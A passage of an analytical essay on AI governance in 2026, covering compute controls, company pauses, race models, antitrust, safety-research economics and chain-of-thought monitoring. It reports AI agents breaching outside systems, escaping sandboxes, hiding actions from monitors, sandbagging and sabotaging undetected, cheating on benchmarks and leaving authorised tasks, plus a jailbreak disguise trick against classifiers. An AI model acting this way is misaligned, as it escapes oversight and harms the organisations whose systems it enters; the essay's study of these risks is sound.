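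The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the figure of about 3. It used over 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher got the figure of 60 in 2025 by looking at how little compute later developers needed to match existing abilities. This includes improvements in post-training, which a test of text prediction mostly misses. It also includes distillation, where a small model seems to need little compute because someone else has already trained the large model it was trained to imitate. And if developers tune their models for the benchmarks, part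 of the apparent progress isn't real.

The relevant estimate depends on what the government is trying to prevent. If strong models are already available to copy, the faster rate is a better guide to how soon others catch up. If a ban has stopped everyone from training a stronger model, nobody has one to distil, and progress could be slower. Small clusters may also gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traced most of the historical gain to changes that help mainly at large scale. If that pattern continues, a threshold would last longer against someone with 325 hidden chips than the table suggests.

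### Is the window really closing?

Barnett's ratings of reversibility are his own judgements, and they depend heavily on how broadly he defines danger. He counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it to help develop a catastrophically harmful one. The window may stay open for years if this definition is read strictly, but if it is read loosely, models that are already public might qualify, and the window has already closed.

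Controlling chips would also still help somewhat after a dangerous model got out. Even if one copy of the model runs on eight chips, someone who wants a hundred thousand copies to do research or attack computers needs a large data centre. Limiting access to chips would therefore help against many uses, though not against a model that could design a pathogen in one conversation.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But this argument would apply equally well in any year, so it can't help a government decide what costs to accept. He expects the immediate costs to be relatively small. But his recommendation to keep chip production concentrated would leave the world dependent on factories in Taiwan that a war or an earthquake could stop. The stricter export controls he recommends could also make China less willing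 to accept the inspections that his plan needs.

He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies, whose data centres are easier to track. A start-up or university would then depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for compute, which would make these companies even more powerful.

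## What can AI companies change on their own?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can badly hurt a customer by refusing to serve it. In January 2021, after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. No government had ordered the companies to do this. Parler went offline within days and returned about a month later with another host.

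AI developers depend on the same kinds of company.

| Kind of company | Examples | What it can grant | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Early access to a model, or its parameters | To train, release or keep serving a model |
| Cloud provider | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Large blocks of compute | To host a developer or its model |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD, Google | An early place in the queue for chips | To supply a buyer |
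| Distribution platform | Apple, Google, Meta | A prominent place on a phone or in an app | To carry a rival's product |

Google is in all four rows, so it competes with some of the companies that rent its chips. Owners of distribution platforms can also shut out competitors. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp starting in January, and European competition authorities investigated.

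A cloud provider could require safety tests before renting a developer ten thousand chips, but the developer might then rent from a competitor. Nvidia has fewer competitors and could set stricter conditions, but it has mainly used its influence in Washington to sell more chips.

### The argument that companies matter most

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the biggest technology companies are geopolitical powers in their own right. They write and enforce the rules in digital spaces that governments only partly control, which gives them a kind of sovereignty there. One of his examples was the removal of Parler, a social network, from Apple's and Google's app stores and Amazon's web hosting after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

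His argument applies even better to frontier developers. They run a new model for weeks or months before outsiders can use it, so they usually see its dangers first. American officials, by contrast, learnt of Fable 5's weakness from Amazon. Developers can also stop work by messaging their own staff.

The political scientist Stephen Walt replied to Bremmer that technology companies still operate on territory that states police and tax. The Fable case supports him too, because Anthropic took its models down within hours of a letter it disagreed with. Companies have the most freedom when a government hasn't decided what it wants, which has been the usual situation in AI.

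### The accidents and pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

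OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It also moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

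OpenAI used those days to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses. Two outside reviewers, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

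OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions show how fast a company can act, but most of them came after something had gone wrong. The August pause did not prevent the September escape. It is also hard to tell how much the pauses cost. OpenAI says the competitive cost was real. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. If some of the idle training chips could serve customers, the pause cost OpenAI less than it seems.

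### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), which Beijing rejected, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that he feared a swarm of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

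Amodei thinks the pause some people wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, as bank supervisors do in some large banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can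 verify compliance.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let evaluators in. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed on 15 September. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Leaving each company to decide for itself would keep the race going.

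In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but objects to giving him so much say. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so Amodei stood to gain a lot from the terms of any slowdown.

### From a dropped pledge to a six-week delay

Anthropic has changed its position on pausing several times. From 2023 it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in a new policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

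In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced steps that did not depend on competitors. Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

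The delay probably did happen, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. It is harder to say how much the delay slowed the company. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

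Competitors didn't wait either. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations.

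Outside evaluators might eventually make such promises easier to check. METR began assessing Anthropic in October. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, and the risk of losing that contract could discourage Accenture from criticizing Anthropic.

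Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want frontier companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. To cross each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next word. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't name anyone to enforce the limits. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the legal power to block training or release.

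### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show what makes the race dynamic stronger or weaker. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

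A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway in $1/n$ of races, and in those it has now added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

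$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1.

For example, two bitter rivals with $e=1$ and $\mu=1$ settle at a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If both chose 0.6, a team that cut its level by 0.01 would gain $0.01\times0.6=0.006$ and lose $0.01/2=0.005$, so both would keep cutting. At 0.4, the same cut would gain only 0.004 and still lose 0.005, so both would raise their safety levels.

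If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It then needs to cut safety only enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level is $\Delta/e$ (again at most 1), where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability. With $\mu=1$ the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
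| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them make the AI race more dangerous. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind takes larger risks.

The AI industry in 2026 is closer to the last column, because companies publish benchmark scores and their products can be compared within hours. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The model predicts little safety when leads are that small, and Anthropic's February policy similarly made a pause depend on a significant lead. Enmity is probably lower between Anthropic and OpenAI than between American and Chinese developers. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

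The race model fits less well in other respects. In it, the race has one finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, companies release one AI model after another, and the July attack involved a research model that OpenAI had not released, so every careless company adds to the risk.

In the model, safety also has only drawbacks for a team. Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, replied that teams have their own reasons to be safe, since an unsafe system may not work well. Amodei says safety also attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition improves safety as well as eroding it, though the evidence is his own account.

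Publishing perplexity scores, as OpenAI has promised to do, would tell rivals more about each other's capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this makes the race more dangerous. But companies can't agree on capability limits without a shared measure, and the researchers also warn that secrecy makes agreements harder. Embedded evaluators could report on safety instead of capabilities, but the model does not cover what happens when rivals can see each other's precautions.

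### Can competitors legally slow down together?

In the race model, fewer teams are better, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Competition law generally discourages such mergers, and it could also forbid an agreement to slow down.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some agreements, including those between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause by AI labs in this category. Even if the court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that price competition between engineers would endanger the public.

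Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself and much higher if they sign an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry a risk between the two. Commitments, notices and penalties would make the pause more reliable, but they would also help prove in court that the companies had an illegal agreement.

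Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulation at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He fears that established companies want to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had discussed safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

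Lehane and Felstead may both be right, because they discuss different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for warning other companies about dangerous behaviour, but not necessarily for agreements on release dates or the pace of development.

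### Shareholders and elections

Shareholders could also object to a long delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, the largest stock market listing in history according to UA.News. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, which makes it harder for shareholders to claim that they were misled. It is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit.

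Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% on the morning Amodei published his second essay. The rise is weak evidence of how investors view safety, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors may also tolerate six weeks but not a year. If the price fell sharply, competitors could raise money more easily than Anthropic, and employees who own shares would lose money.

Companies also spend money to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political action committee launched in August 2025, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants light national rules rather than separate state laws. In the midterm campaign it opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates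 who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own groups to spend on state elections.

The effect of this money is hard to measure because donors often support candidates who would have won anyway. It could matter even if it changes few election results, since a legislator who has watched a well-funded campaign against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Brockman signed the White House Accord and co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on AI, but he also helped fund a campaign against a sponsor of binding rules.

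### What staff can do

Employees can influence their companies in ways that shareholders and regulators can't, because they know what happens inside and can refuse to do the work. In July, OpenAI researchers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soon afterwards, Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff. Amodei used the letter's phrase in his September essay and linked to the letter.

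The letter may have changed both chief executives' minds, or only given them public support for what they already wanted. The Hugging Face attack happened shortly before the letter and could explain much of the change.

In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that AI researchers and engineers are geopolitical actors because they shape technology that governments use to gain power. She draws on work by Haydn Belfield, who found that a shared culture and a shortage of skilled people helped AI workers organise. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew its contract.

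The Maven protest did not stop the programme, because other contractors did the work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped that promise in 2025. Reis sees some evidence that large AI companies have since done more military work with less resistance from staff. But in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after newspaper reports of mass surveillance and months of staff protests. It had dismissed several protesters during those months.

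Reis wants researchers and AI workers to develop tools together that would help the workers consider the political effects of their work and act collectively. Her position paper does not test whether such tools would change what a company does. Staff also have less bargaining power if AI can replace part of their work. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a threat by programmers to stop work may already be weaker than it was in 2018.

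## How does safety research change what happens?

An engineer who leaves Anthropic in protest can no longer influence its next model, but developers everywhere can still use a safety method she has published. Research steers AI when it makes a safeguard cheaper, produces evidence that changes somebody's decision, or gives people a new option.

### Making a safeguard cheaper

Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to spot conversations that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But it raised computing costs by 23.7%, and Claude refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these burdens limited where the company could use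 it.

Attackers had learnt to disguise dangerous answers, for example by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings", and the old filter failed to detect this because it read the answer without the question. To improve it, the researchers first built a filter that read both together. This made such attacks easier to catch, but the new filter cost 50% more to run.

They then saved far more than that by checking in two stages. A detector called a probe, which needs very little computing power, checks the internal calculations that Claude already makes while writing. It passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which can block them. The new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. For a company that spends $5 billion a year on running its models, the filter's cost would fall from about $1.2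 billion to $50 million.

The evidence for the savings is stronger than the evidence for better protection. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the new system and found one serious weakness. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier, more expensive two-stage version. At that rate, they would have expected to find 1.7 in the new system, so the improvement could easily be luck.

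### When would a developer pay for a safeguard?

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $200 million and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the accident would cost the developer $10 billion, the safeguard saves it $100 million on average, so a developer that considers only its own money will not adopt it.

In general, such a developer adopts a safeguard if

$$\Delta p\times L+F>C$$

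where $\Delta p$ is the cut in the chance of an accident, $L$ is the developer's own loss from one, $F$ is the penalty it expects for going without and $C$ is the safeguard's cost.

| What changes | Cost | Benefit to the developer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200m | $100m | −$100m |
| Research lowers the cost | $80m | $100m | +$20m |
| Government sets a $150m penalty | $200m | $250m | +$50m |
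| Research shows that the safeguard cuts the risk by three points, not one | $200m | $300m | +$100m |

The penalty works only if the developer expects a high enough chance of being caught. If that chance is below two thirds, the expected penalty is less than $100 million and the developer still goes without the safety measure. Research and penalties can also work together. If researchers cut the cost only to $150 million, an expected penalty of just over $50 million would be enough.

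The answer changes again when the calculation includes harm to others. Suppose the accident would also cost hospitals, other companies and the public $40 billion. The total harm is then $50 billion, so cutting the accident's probability by one percentage point is worth $500 million. The original $200 million safeguard would bring society a net gain of $300 million, but the developer would lose $100 million by adopting it. The developer would break even if courts made it pay for a quarter of the harm to others.

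So cheaper safeguards help most when their cost is already close to what a developer would willingly pay. If research could not get the cost below $100 million, the developer in this example would still need another reason to pay for them, such as a penalty, legal liability or moral concern.

### Evidence that changes a decision

In practice, nobody knows whether a safeguard cuts the risk by one percentage point or three, and developers often don't know whether a model is dangerous enough to need it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tries to reduce this uncertainty. In 2025 its testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI used them to make fixes.

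Evidence can change a decision without proving that a model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, draws on over 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra models "may have" a critical level of hacking ability. It then required its strictest security for work on them and kept many jobs paused until those jobs met the new standard.

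These findings had an effect partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published policies linking certain test results to stronger safeguards. Other findings have no such policy. Only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools have any safeguards, according to BISI's briefing, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many of the riskiest tools are open source, so no single company can fix the problem.

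Tests can also mislead. Pre-release test results do not always predict how a model behaves in use (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). A developer could then drop a necessary safeguard because of a clean result.

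Quite small organisations can gather the evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which depends partly on grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

### Can AI systems do alignment research?

If AI systems could do reliable alignment research, a developer that found a fault in a new model could try hundreds of fixes within days. That option hardly existed before 2026. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

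For each failure, four agents first reviewed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results, and a monitoring model checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could build on one another's methods, but they were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

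The score for each benchmark $b$ was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

For example, a model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c_b$ over three to five benchmarks. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero even if it does well on the others, so agents could not succeed by fixing one narrow symptom.

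For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic.

The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human. But the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but it only weakly supports the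 claim that they have better ideas than humans.

Developers will eventually need to align models that are more capable than the systems doing the research. In a first trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created only about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten failures.

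A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, while others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. However, they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The paper's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

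Many important alignment problems, such as judging whether a long safety argument for a new model is correct, have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents doing this research could produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices, leading a developer to release a dangerous model believing it was safe. UK AISI's summary adds that agents with the same training may share blind spots, so having a second agent check the work may help less than having a second person check it. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this problem, so their success does not address the warning.

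### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Measuring alignment can also get harder as models improve. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers scan it for signs of deception or sabotage. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that this monitoring worked less well for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

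OpenAI also concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the fall could mean only that they had less to check. Automated alignment researchers would face the same problem, because they can only improve what somebody can still measure.

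Astra also shows how a company can fail to act fully on research that its own staff helped to produce. In 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported. Astra nevertheless uses a looped Transformer, a more efficient design that runs calculations through the same layers several times before producing a word. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing anything down.

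The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried more that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's lower scores. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Like the developer in the example above, OpenAI gets all the benefit of a more efficient model but bears only part of the harm if monitoring stops working everywhere.

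The research still had some effect. Because OpenAI had ways to measure monitorability, it noticed the decline and published it. It also added monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant compute.

### What science could and could not do for the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

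$$\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_3}\rightarrow\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O}\rightarrow\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Governments acted first where substitutes were cheap. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, since other propellants worked well. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica. The next year DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

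In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists did not confirm that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone loss until after the signing. In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to require a full phase-out, and they created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

Molina and Rowland gave governments a reason to act, but the treaty came 13 years later. Substitutes made it affordable, and under the treaty companies could switch without being undercut by competitors that didn't. Regulation also helped research, because DuPont worked harder on substitutes when it expected rules. Similarly, a developer that expects a $150 million penalty has a good reason to fund research into a cheaper safeguard.

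The ozone problem was easier than AI in some ways. A refrigerator with a substitute gas still keeps food cold, and no government thought it might lose a war by giving up CFCs. Governments could also track CFC production at a small number of factories, whereas researchers are still working out how rivals could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

### Safety research that also advances capabilities

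Some safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, trained AI systems on human judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Several of them saw the method as a way to align AI with what people want. OpenAI later used it on language models. In 2022 human judges preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method also helped make ChatGPT good enough for a mass market later that year.

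Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in 2023 that it had sped up AI only modestly, because others would soon have done something similar. That is plausible, though nobody can check it. The work also gave developers a practical way to make models refuse dangerous requests.

Automated alignment research has the same drawback. The code for Chen and colleagues' system is public, so someone could replace its deception benchmarks with hacking benchmarks, and the agents would then look for ways to make models better at hacking. A filter that blocks weapons requests is much less useful for building stronger models, but it can still let a company release one sooner. In June 2026, a new classifier helped Anthropic get Fable 5 back on sale.

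The risk of speeding up the AI race depends on the kind of research. A funder worried about this could favour filters, tests and monitors over general methods for training models.

### Can the research keep up?

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, told AAP that the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge". Funding for safety research is growing very fast from a small base. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis and Buhl's co-authors.

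The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. This total counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and it includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its AI resilience grants. In 2025 the listed funders gave roughly $570 million, about 0.2% of American private investment in AI that year. These figures exclude developers' own spending on safety, and not all the money goes to research.

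The number of people working on AI safety is growing more slowly than the funding. By a rough estimate, about 1,100 people worked on it full-time in 2025, around 600 of them on technical problems, compared with 400 in total in 2022. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Such counts depend heavily on who qualifies as a safety researcher, since an engineer who secures a data centre may or may not be included. Coefficient Giving says a shortage of its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, so tripling the money will not triple the research in the same year.

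Agents at $4 an hour could make up for some of this shortage, but Chen and colleagues expect them to be slower on harder problems. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each training run took half an hour. Studying a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days takes much longer experiments. Developers often get quicker feedback on whether a model has become more capable, so alignment research could keep improving and still fall further behind capabilities. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would be especially valuable for these slow problems, because more agents cannot shorten an experiment that has to run for a week.

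## Can research on verification make an agreement between rivals possible?

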